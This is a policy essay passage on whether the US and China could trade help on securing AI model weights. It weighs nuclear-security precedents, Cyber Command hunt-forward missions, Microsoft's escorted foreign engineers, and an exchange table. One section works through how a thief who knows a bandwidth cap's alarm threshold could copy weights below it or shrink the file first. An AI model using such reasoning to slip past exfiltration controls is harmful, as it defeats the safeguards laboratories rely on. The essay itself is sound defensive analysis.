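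Access improved later, though not everywhere. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, by 2007 the two American departments involved had spent about $920 million on warhead security and helped protect 62 sites, but Russia still kept them out of two sites with many buildings and vast amounts of nuclear material.

The Americans also set limits. In January 2003, new guidelines generally prohibited help to sites where warheads were deployed with missiles or bombs, because better security there might strengthen Russia's military. The Department of Energy then decided against further work at many naval sites where it had already installed a first round of improvements.

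RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites PALs as a reason to help a competitor be safer, but raises a similar worry that the United States might also help China build more capable AI. American engineers who repaired a Chinese laboratory's computing cluster, for example, might pass on tricks for running it efficiently. RAND suggests that it may be safer to discuss risk management and incident reporting than to cooperate on technical work. The nuclear cases support this caution for work inside a laboratory, but they are a weaker argument against sharing a simple technical idea.

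### What American "hunt forward" teams see and take home

Governments already do hands-on security work on foreign computer networks, though usually for friendly countries. U.S. Cyber Command, the part of the American military that attacks and defends networks, sends teams abroad to look for intruders in what it calls hunt forward operations. Its commander told the Senate that it ran 22 of these operations in 17 countries in 2023, SecurityWeek reported.

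U.S. Cyber Command's *Cyber 101* (2022) describes the missions as strictly defensive and says teams go only where a partner government has invited them. The teams watch the host's networks for signs of an attack, and their findings also help protect networks in the United States.

Hands-on hardening can show the visiting team a great deal. According to U.S. Cyber Command, an American team spent three months on Lithuania's national defence systems and foreign ministry networks, ending in May 2022. To find an intruder, the team would have needed to know what normal activity looked like, such as which machines connect to each other and when administrators log in. A foreign spy would want to know the same things to blend in.

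On a second mission, the Americans worked with the IT department of Lithuania's interior ministry. U.S. Cyber Command reported that the Lithuanians chose which networks the team examined and which came first. This limited what the team saw, but a host that doesn't know where the intruders are may exclude the network they are using.

Teams bring home malware and knowledge of how attackers behave. The Record reported that the first missions, in Ukraine, Montenegro and North Macedonia, collected malware samples shortly before the American elections of November 2018. Cyber Command was looking for unfamiliar Russian tools that might also turn up in the United States. That month it began publishing samples on VirusTotal, a website where security companies check suspicious files.

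Before publishing a malware sample, Cyber Command considers what the release would give away. Internal documents obtained by Vice show that analysts first judge whether the program is unusual enough and suitable for release. They must have the program and, if it is secret, get it declassified. Several other offices then see it. One stated purpose of publishing is to "impose costs" on hostile governments, whose hackers have to replace a tool once everyone can recognise it.

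The host has some say in what happens to the findings. After a three-month mission in Albania, which followed two Iranian cyberattacks, an American team gave its technical findings to the Albanian government. Such teams can ask a partner's permission to share findings with American companies and agencies, according to Potomac Officers Club's *US Cyber National Mission Force Conducts Threat Detection Activity With Albania*. U.S. Cyber Command also published indicators of compromise in close coordination with Ukraine's security service. Outsiders can't tell whether teams keep anything without the host's knowledge.

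GovCIO Media's *CYBERCOM Takes Offensive Stance on Cyber Readiness with Hunt Forward Operations* reports that the missions let the Pentagon make more use of offensive tactics. This doesn't necessarily contradict the official description, because a team that only defends Albania's network can still bring home a sample of Iranian code that helps other Americans attack Iran.

Albania and Lithuania accept these drawbacks because they fear Iran or Russia more than they fear the United States. A Chinese laboratory would not accept them. An American team hunting for criminals on the laboratory's network might find a program that belonged to an American intelligence agency. The team would then have to either report the program, which would end the agency's access, or leave it in place. The laboratory knows this, so it could never fully believe an American team that reported a clean network.

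The team might also find a program that belonged to Chinese intelligence, which may have its own reasons to watch a private laboratory. The Americans would then learn how Chinese spies work. Chinese intelligence would probably oppose the visit for this reason alone.

### Microsoft's engineers in China and their American escorts

The obvious precaution is for the host to supervise everything that foreign helpers do. In July 2025, ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had long been using engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud computer systems, under the supervision of Americans called digital escorts.

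According to ProPublica, only American citizens with security clearances may handle the Pentagon's most sensitive data. Microsoft designed an arrangement to satisfy officials who worried about its foreign staff. Engineers abroad explained what needed doing and escorts with the right clearances entered the commands, so formally no foreigner touched the system.

But the escorts' clearances showed only that they were trustworthy, and many lacked the expertise to judge the code they were entering. Some were former soldiers with little coding experience, supervising far more skilled engineers. An escort could stop an engineer from opening a forbidden file, but might not notice that a routine-looking repair also created a hidden way in.

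The arrangement lasted nearly ten years, and the Pentagon may not have fully understood it. Microsoft said it had told the government about it, but a security plan the company submitted did not mention operations in China or foreign engineers, ProPublica reported. Microsoft also confirmed using similar escorts in a cloud service for other parts of the government, according to ProPublica.

The US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, quickly wrote that foreign engineers from any country should never maintain Pentagon systems, and Microsoft soon stopped using staff in China for that work, ProPublica reported. The Pentagon later softened this position, telling ProPublica that using engineers in other countries with digital escorts might be "an acceptable risk". In September 2025 the Pentagon banned suppliers from using staff based in China on its systems and required them to keep a digital record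 of maintenance by other foreign engineers, according to ProPublica.

ProPublica showed that the arrangement was vulnerable, but not that a Chinese engineer had abused it. The case is still a serious warning about hands-on help. A laboratory asks for help because the visitors know more than its own staff, which also means its staff can't reliably supervise them. Keeping a record of their work helps somewhat, because better-qualified people can study it afterwards, but they may find a backdoor only after someone has used it to copy the weights.

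The episode also suggests that American politicians would object if a laboratory invited Chinese engineers to harden its systems. The engineers in this case worked for an American company under American supervision, and the Pentagon still banned them within about two months of the first report.

### Hardening that reveals less

Rivals can avoid much of the exposure if the helper never touches the live system. The nuclear and cyber cases suggest three ways to do this. The helper can supply sealed equipment that the recipient may inspect, advise on a design that the recipient builds itself, or work on a copy of the system.

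Sealed equipment suits simple devices that contain none of the helper's secrets, such as devices that limit how fast data can leave a building. An American supplier could send a Chinese laboratory 20 of these limiters with complete drawings and source code. The laboratory could pick ten at random to take apart, then install some of the rest. It could check the seals on the ones it installed to see whether anyone had opened them in transit.

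If the supplier had tampered with one device, the laboratory would have a 50% chance of picking it, and if it had tampered with five, the chance of picking at least one would be about 98%. These figures assume inspectors recognise tampering when they see it. Choosing devices at random doesn't help against a flaw built into all 20, which the inspectors would have to find in the design. Britain's experience with Huawei suggests this is slow work even for a device far simpler than a telephone exchange. The devices should also be unable to receive updates from the supplier, who could otherwise add a hidden way in later.

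The supplier would still know which device the laboratory uses, so this method suits only devices that stay secure when attackers understand them.

Advice on the recipient's own design avoids foreign equipment. A Chinese team could design a vault for its weights, show American experts a simplified version and ask which parts would fail. The Americans could use negative guidance where a full answer would describe their own systems. The Chinese would then build the vault with their own suppliers and choose their own codes and alarm limits, as the Russians did with TOBOS. This takes longer, and the Americans can't correct mistakes made during construction.

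Maintenance is easier when the recipient has built the system. GAO told Congress in 2003 that Russia had failed to pay the running costs of security equipment the Americans had installed at nuclear material sites, so the Department of Energy planned to spend another $171 million to keep it working. Computer systems need attention even more often, and a laboratory that relies on foreign engineers for repairs has to keep letting them in. The Russian Navy's centre on the Kola peninsula trained Russian staff to maintain Russian equipment. It also collected records of failures, which would have been useful to a thief but could stay in Russia.

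The third method, working on a copy, requires a compromise over the copy's accuracy. An exact copy of a laboratory's network would reveal almost as much as the network itself. An imitation like the one in Moscow reveals much less, but it won't include the forgotten account or misconfigured firewall that a gang would use. The American engineers could find flaws in the general design, but the laboratory's own staff would have to find the local mistakes.

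A checking tool could help a rival's laboratory find weaknesses in its own systems. The center at Sergiev Posad was to have software for assessing how vulnerable a storage site was. Similarly, American experts could write a program that looks for old accounts, missing security updates and insecure settings, and publish its source code. The laboratory would run it on machines with no outside connection and keep the results, so the Americans would not learn what it found or even whether anyone had used it.

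Some hardening doesn't involve the rival's laboratory. American and Chinese laboratories use many of the same open-source programs, so an American team that fixes a flaw in one of them protects both. The fix reveals nothing about any particular Chinese laboratory, although attackers can study it, as they can any published fix.

None of these methods reduces how much access American spies lose. A flaw is equally closed to them whether a laboratory fixes it with a published tool or an American engineer fixes it by hand.

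## Which kinds of help could rivals trade, and on what terms?

Rivals that expect to keep spying could fairly safely trade published standards at about SL3, courses in a mock laboratory, root causes of past incidents, tools that let a laboratory check itself, and the results of audits without the details. They should leave out unfixed flaws, visiting inspectors and work on live systems. The table gives the reasons. In the two rows on audits, the recipient is the side whose laboratory the auditors check.

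| Kind of help | Exposure of the helper | Exposure of the recipient | Access the helper's spies lose | Benefit against non-state actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published standard, about SL3 | Very low: rivals already assume most of it | None: a laboratory can follow it quietly | Low: spies have other ways in | Moderate: good advice, but nobody checks |
| Published standard, SL5 | Low: hints at planned defences | None: a laboratory can follow it quietly | High: it aims to stop intelligence services | High but slow: buildings and chips take years |
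| Course in an imitation laboratory | Low: shows who teaches and what they stress | Low: trainees ask about invented systems | Low to high: depends on the lesson | Moderate to high: staff learn to spot a theft |
| General lessons and root causes | Low: the laboratory has fixed the fault | Almost none: it need not reply | Low: closes a few common ways in | Moderate: shows how sensible rules fail |
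| Indicators left by gangs | Low to high: may point to a source | Low: it can search its logs in private | Low: they identify one gang | Moderate but brief: gangs change servers |
| Unrepaired flaws | High: a way into the helper's own laboratories | Low: the helper already knew the flaw | High: a repair closes a way in | High after a repair, harmful if word leaks first |
| Audit by national auditors, results only | Very low: a shared checklist | Very low: one sentence a year | Low at SL3: auditors may find some spies | Moderate: pushes laboratories to fix the basics |
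| Audit by the rival's inspectors | Low: shows what they look for | Very high: they see most defences | Moderate: the laboratory repairs what they find | High: hard to fake |
| Checking tools and design advice | Low: shows which faults the helper tests for | Low: the laboratory keeps the results | Moderate: closes common ways in | Moderate to high: finds forgotten accounts |
| Hands-on work on a live system | High: shows skills and methods | Very high: gives visitors a map of the site | High: closes whatever they find | High: fixes local mistakes |

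The grades are judgements based mainly on cases from nuclear security and ordinary cybersecurity. The grades of low exposure draw on cases such as the American publicity for coded locks and the mock-up of a Russian warhead store. The grades of high exposure draw on Microsoft's early warnings about flaws, Britain's Huawei centre and the Pentagon's digital escorts.

How much a government reveals by advising a rival depends mostly on how it passes on the advice, while the access it loses to the rival's systems depends on what the rival then repairs. The government can therefore first decide which weaknesses it is willing to see fixed, then look for the least revealing way to pass on the advice.

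### One safeguard in all five forms

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), for example, describes a limit on how fast data can leave the servers that hold model weights. Anthropic adopted this limit, along with other measures, when it released its Claude Opus 4 model. It considered the limit more experimental than most of the other measures, which followed established practice.

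The limit works because a model's weights are much larger than the text it normally sends out. Anthropic gave no figure for the cap, so suppose it is 10 megabits a second. The servers can still send about 200,000 words of English every second, but a terabyte of weights takes a little over nine days to leave. That gives security staff time to notice the theft and cut the connection.

The cap has to cover the whole site. If it applied separately to each of 20 servers, a thief could send a twentieth of the file from each and finish in about 11 hours. Even under a site-wide cap, he could cut the file to a quarter of its size by storing each weight less precisely. That would reduce the nine days to a little over two, though the stolen model might perform somewhat worse.

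As with other safeguards, a laboratory can safely publish the idea but not the settings. Suppose staff get an alert when an unfamiliar address receives an average of more than 2 megabits a second over an hour. A thief who doesn't know the threshold and sends at full speed sets off the alert after 12 minutes, having copied less than a thousandth of the file. One who knows it can send at 1.9 megabits a second and take the whole file in seven weeks. If he also knows the cap, he can plan the theft before he breaks in. Anthropic explained what the control was for but published neither number, so a laboratory in Hangzhou could copy the idea without learning how to defeat Anthropic's version.

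A course could teach staff how to choose a cap on outbound traffic. The hard part is finding out what normally leaves the system. Anthropic said that introducing such a cap had forced it to find this out, which also helped it detect attacks. Trainees could practise on invented traffic. Instructors should stop them from asking about real traffic, because someone who asks how to allow for a nightly backup has probably revealed that his laboratory exempts its backups from the cap.

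Incident reports are also likely to cover exemptions like this. Suppose a gang steals weights over a backup connection that the cap doesn't cover. The laboratory could report that nobody had reviewed the exemption since the backup system changed. It could leave out the name of the system, the address that received the data and how long the theft went unnoticed. Other laboratories would still know to review their own exemptions.

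A national auditor could certify that copying the laboratory's largest model over the network would take at least 30 days. A rival that knew the model filled a terabyte could work out that the bandwidth cap was no higher than about 3 megabits a second, but would learn nothing about the alarm. The auditor should not report the exact copying time, because anyone who knew the model's size could then calculate the exact cap.

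Engineers who installed the cap themselves would need to know every outgoing connection, every exemption and the alarm settings. They could instead supply drawings of a suitable device and let the laboratory's staff install it.

The helper's spies would lose the same access under all five forms, and perhaps less than they fear. The cap makes it harder to copy the weights, but many spies want to know what a laboratory is planning or what its experiments have found. Ten gigabytes of documents would pass through the capped connection in a little over two hours, and most documents are probably on other machines anyway. The cap therefore suits a government that cares more about understanding its rival's AI than about running stolen copies of it.

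Anthropic designed its security package to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees without access to the weights. The package did not cover state operations aimed specifically at the company.

### What Bucknall and colleagues found, and what they left out

The closest published assessment is the 2025 paper by Bucknall and colleagues on where rivals could cooperate on technical AI safety in general. According to its abstract, cooperation might advance dangerous abilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. The body of the paper divides the first of these risks into two separate problems, research that improves everyone's AI and research that helps a rival catch up.

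Bucknall and colleagues apply these risks to four areas of research. One is verification mechanisms, which check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. These are fairly safe because they can be limited to claims that both sides already know about. A partner might still build in a backdoor that lets it fake compliance, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the mechanisms in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

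Protocols are written procedures and best practices. They mostly set down what everyone already knows, and nobody needs access to anyone else's systems to write them. The main danger is political, since states and companies sometimes use standards bodies to favour themselves.

Shared infrastructure, such as a joint computing cluster, is riskier because a partner could tamper with it or use it to build something harmful. Evaluations, which test what models can do, are also harder to share. A technique for getting a model's best performance in a test may also make the model more capable in ordinary use, and tests of hacking ability may involve government secrets.

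Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas, though they don't advise against the other two. Official plans only partly match this advice. The exchange on testing that Bessent expects between the two governments would fall under protocols if it covers when to test and who should see the results, but under one of the harder areas if it covers how to bring out a model's hacking skills.

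Bucknall and colleagues suggest three joint projects on securing model weights. Rivals could study encryption methods for very large models, work out how a third party could check a laboratory's security without accessing the weights, and agree on how tamper-resistant hardware should connect to the rest of a system. Countries have already written encryption standards together through the International Organization for Standardization while building their own secure versions. Bucknall and colleagues advise partners to share only high-level protocols and avoid revealing weaknesses in existing systems.

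The risks the paper discusses all concern what a rival might gain from cooperation. It doesn't consider the spying access a government loses when its rival's security improves. An intelligence agency could therefore agree with every finding in the paper and still object to a joint standard for protecting weights, particularly one strict enough to keep the agency out. The paper also leaves the specific benefits of cooperation to later research, so it can't show whether they would outweigh this loss.

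*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) advises participants in track II talks, which are unofficial meetings between experts, to discuss a protective measure only when detailed knowledge of it doesn't make it easier to bypass. By this test, they could discuss the idea of a data cap but not the threshold that sets off its alarm. The paper itself says the details of how developers secure weights might be too risky to share.

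They also point out that if a developer suddenly tightens its security, its rivals may conclude that it has built a more dangerous model. Anthropic said publicly that it adopted its new protections because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed them. A Chinese laboratory with an unannounced model would reveal something similar by asking for an urgent course on SL4. Both sides could avoid this by holding courses on a fixed timetable and sending staff whether or not they had a new model.

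### Terms that lower the cost

Reciprocity can make some help worthwhile that a state would not give away for nothing. In the earlier formula for published standards, the chance of adoption (*p*) times the benefit minus the lost access (*b* − *l*) had to exceed the cost of exposure (*e*). If the helper also receives something worth *s* in return, the exchange is worthwhile when

*p*(*b* − *l*) + *s* > *e*.

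Suppose, with invented values, that adoption is 50% likely, the benefit is 10, the lost access 16 and the exposure 1. The helper would lose 4 overall by giving the advice away, so it should trade only if the help it gets back is worth more than 4. That help may be valuable partly because it keeps the rival's spies out. When both sides improve their security, each loses some access and gains some protection from the other's spies.

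However, *s* is easy to overestimate. A rival's advice adds nothing if the laboratory could have found it in a public document. A skilled developer may also learn little from a less skilled one.

The terms should depend on what both sides can see. In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to hack for trade secrets with the intent of giving their companies an advantage. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* points out that neither side trusts the other to judge intent. A promise to stop spying on AI laboratories would have the same problem, but both sides could check a promise to send three root causes by the end of March. If one side kept sending worthless ones, the other could stop without having lost much.

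A third-party host could make reports harder to trace. For example, an institute in Singapore could collect root-cause reports from several countries, remove any remaining names and send the reports out in batches of at least ten. Readers would then have trouble telling whether a particular failure happened in California, Shanghai or London. But the host would see the originals, and its own government or a hacker might get hold of them. Each laboratory should therefore remove anything that identifies its systems before it sends a report.

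Delaying a report gives laboratories time to repair a fault before a rival reads about it. The sender could wait until it had fixed the fault and other laboratories at home had had 90 days to check for it. Sending reports on fixed dates would also help. If Washington normally sent nothing and then sent an urgent note about contractors' accounts, Beijing would guess that something had just happened. A quarterly batch of recent and old lessons would reveal less. An emergency alert about stolen weights would need different rules, because banks can't wait three months to prepare.

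Each side's intelligence agencies should check an item before it is shared, to see whether it would reveal a source or cut off important access to the other side's systems. Agencies have reasons to refuse too often, as Swire argued about government secrecy in general. The rules could let an item go out after 30 days unless an agency objected in writing, in which case a senior official outside the agency would decide. The agency should be able to hold an item back but not to alter the advice. If Chinese experts found that an American agency had weakened a recommendation to protect its own access, they would have little reason to trust later ones.

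These checks also reveal a little information. If American reports cover every common cause of theft except faulty backups, Chinese analysts may wonder why. The two sides can reduce this risk by agreeing on a short list of topics beforehand. Either agency can keep a whole subject it considers sensitive off the list without giving a reason.

Starting small limits the damage if an exchange goes wrong. ChinaTalk suggests beginning with the most tractable areas, perhaps with a working group on one or two of them. EconoTimes reported that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of technical information that doesn't reveal sensitive details, though he warned that distrust could hold it back. As a first step, each side could send the other three root causes, at least a year old, of security problems involving former employees' accounts. If that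 went well, they could try a training course in a mock laboratory. The existing US–China dialogue could include such exchanges but doesn't require them.

### Is the safest help too weak to matter?

Advice is often safe to share because it is already widely known. Anyone can read RAND's report on protecting weights, and a laboratory that has ignored it for two years may not act on it just because an American official sends a copy. Many laboratories probably lack staff and time more than ideas. Anthropic's security package included more than 100 new controls, and 5.2% of the company's employees worked on security or in related jobs. A rival can share a list of controls, but it can't supply people to run them without sending engineers to the laboratory. Low-exposure help may also fail against gangs with an AI model that can find undisclosed flaws.

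Security staff often fail to do things they know they should, as the unchanged factory passwords in Huawei's equipment showed. Practice, checking tools and explanations of root causes can help by showing staff where they aren't following a familiar rule. Exchanging audit results might help more, since a manager who expects an outside check has a reason to fund repairs.

The safest help therefore probably has a real but modest benefit, largest for laboratories that can afford to improve their security but have not yet done so. Since it costs so little, it doesn't need to prevent many thefts to be worthwhile. It would do harm if governments treated it as a substitute for securing their own laboratories.

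### Does the weaker side gain more?

Bessent said in May that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead in AI, according to Lawder. If he was right, American officials might worry that China would learn more from an exchange than it taught.

The less skilled side usually learns more from a course, but the value of what it learns depends on what it has to protect. As long as Chinese developers keep so few weights secret, better protection would help them little and barely hinder American spies. American developers would benefit more from a good new idea, but they are less likely to hear one.

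This balance would change if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models. They would then have more to protect from criminals and American spies, and would still know what they had been taught about protecting it. A government that teaches its rival to guard weights should consider the models its rival may have in five years, as well as today's.

Some American officials may also care more about keeping their lead than about the total benefit, and would then oppose an exchange that helps both sides if it helps China more. This objection is strongest when security advice also shows how to build better AI, which a rule about former employees' accounts does not do. Guest and Williams expect that discussing suitable safeguards would make dangerous AI harder for others to obtain, and so reduce its spread overall, even if a little more knowledge passed between the United States and China.

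### Are the talks themselves a chance to spy?

In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former senior American officials have argued that talking to China about AI is good for US national security even if the talks achieve nothing else. One of them, Jeannette Chu, was the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. She said talks show the Americans where China is going with AI and what has succeeded or failed. She asked whether the United States wanted to cut itself off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

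Chu's argument might help persuade an American intelligence agency to accept an exchange. When a Chinese laboratory follows American advice, the agency may lose a way into it, but the agency can learn from what Chinese experts ask and whom Beijing sends. Hecker's visits to China's nuclear weapons institutes in the 1990s gave the Americans this kind of knowledge.

The same argument gives Beijing a reason to be careful. Chinese officials can also read Chu's remarks and send diplomats who know nothing useful about any laboratory. If both sides come mainly to listen, they won't learn much about security or about each other. Written reports and imitation laboratories make an exchange safer, but also less useful for gathering intelligence. A government has to decide whether it wants security help or intelligence more, because experts will stop asking useful questions if they expect every question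 to end up in an intelligence file.

Some American politicians expect China to benefit from the talks in this way. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor in May that he was not sure China was a trustworthy partner and thought a dialogue would probably involve China stealing intellectual property. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat who used to work at the State Department, was open to talks but wanted more detail, and Senator James Lankford, a Republican, supported them.

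Blumenthal didn't explain how the theft would happen. Chinese hackers can already attack American laboratories without a dialogue, so the added risk depends on how much easier a dialogue would make their work. A meeting could help them find an engineer to recruit, and a shared document could carry malicious code. The two sides could exchange plain text through a computer with no connection to any laboratory, and send instructors who have no access to model weights. With these precautions, a report on an old root cause would add very little to what a capable intelligence service can do.

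Microsoft's experience with its early-warning programme gives the sceptics a much better case against sharing unpatched flaws. They are also right that an exchange can fail for political reasons even when no leak is proven, as happened between the American and Chinese weapons laboratories after the Cox report.

Even without stealing anything, Beijing could exploit a dialogue by demanding concessions in return for attending. Guest and Williams note that American policymakers sometimes complain about having to make such concessions. The United States has less reason to make them when offering the safest kinds of help. If a standard or root cause is worth sharing without getting anything in return, Washington can publish it, and Chinese laboratories can read it whether or not their government attends.
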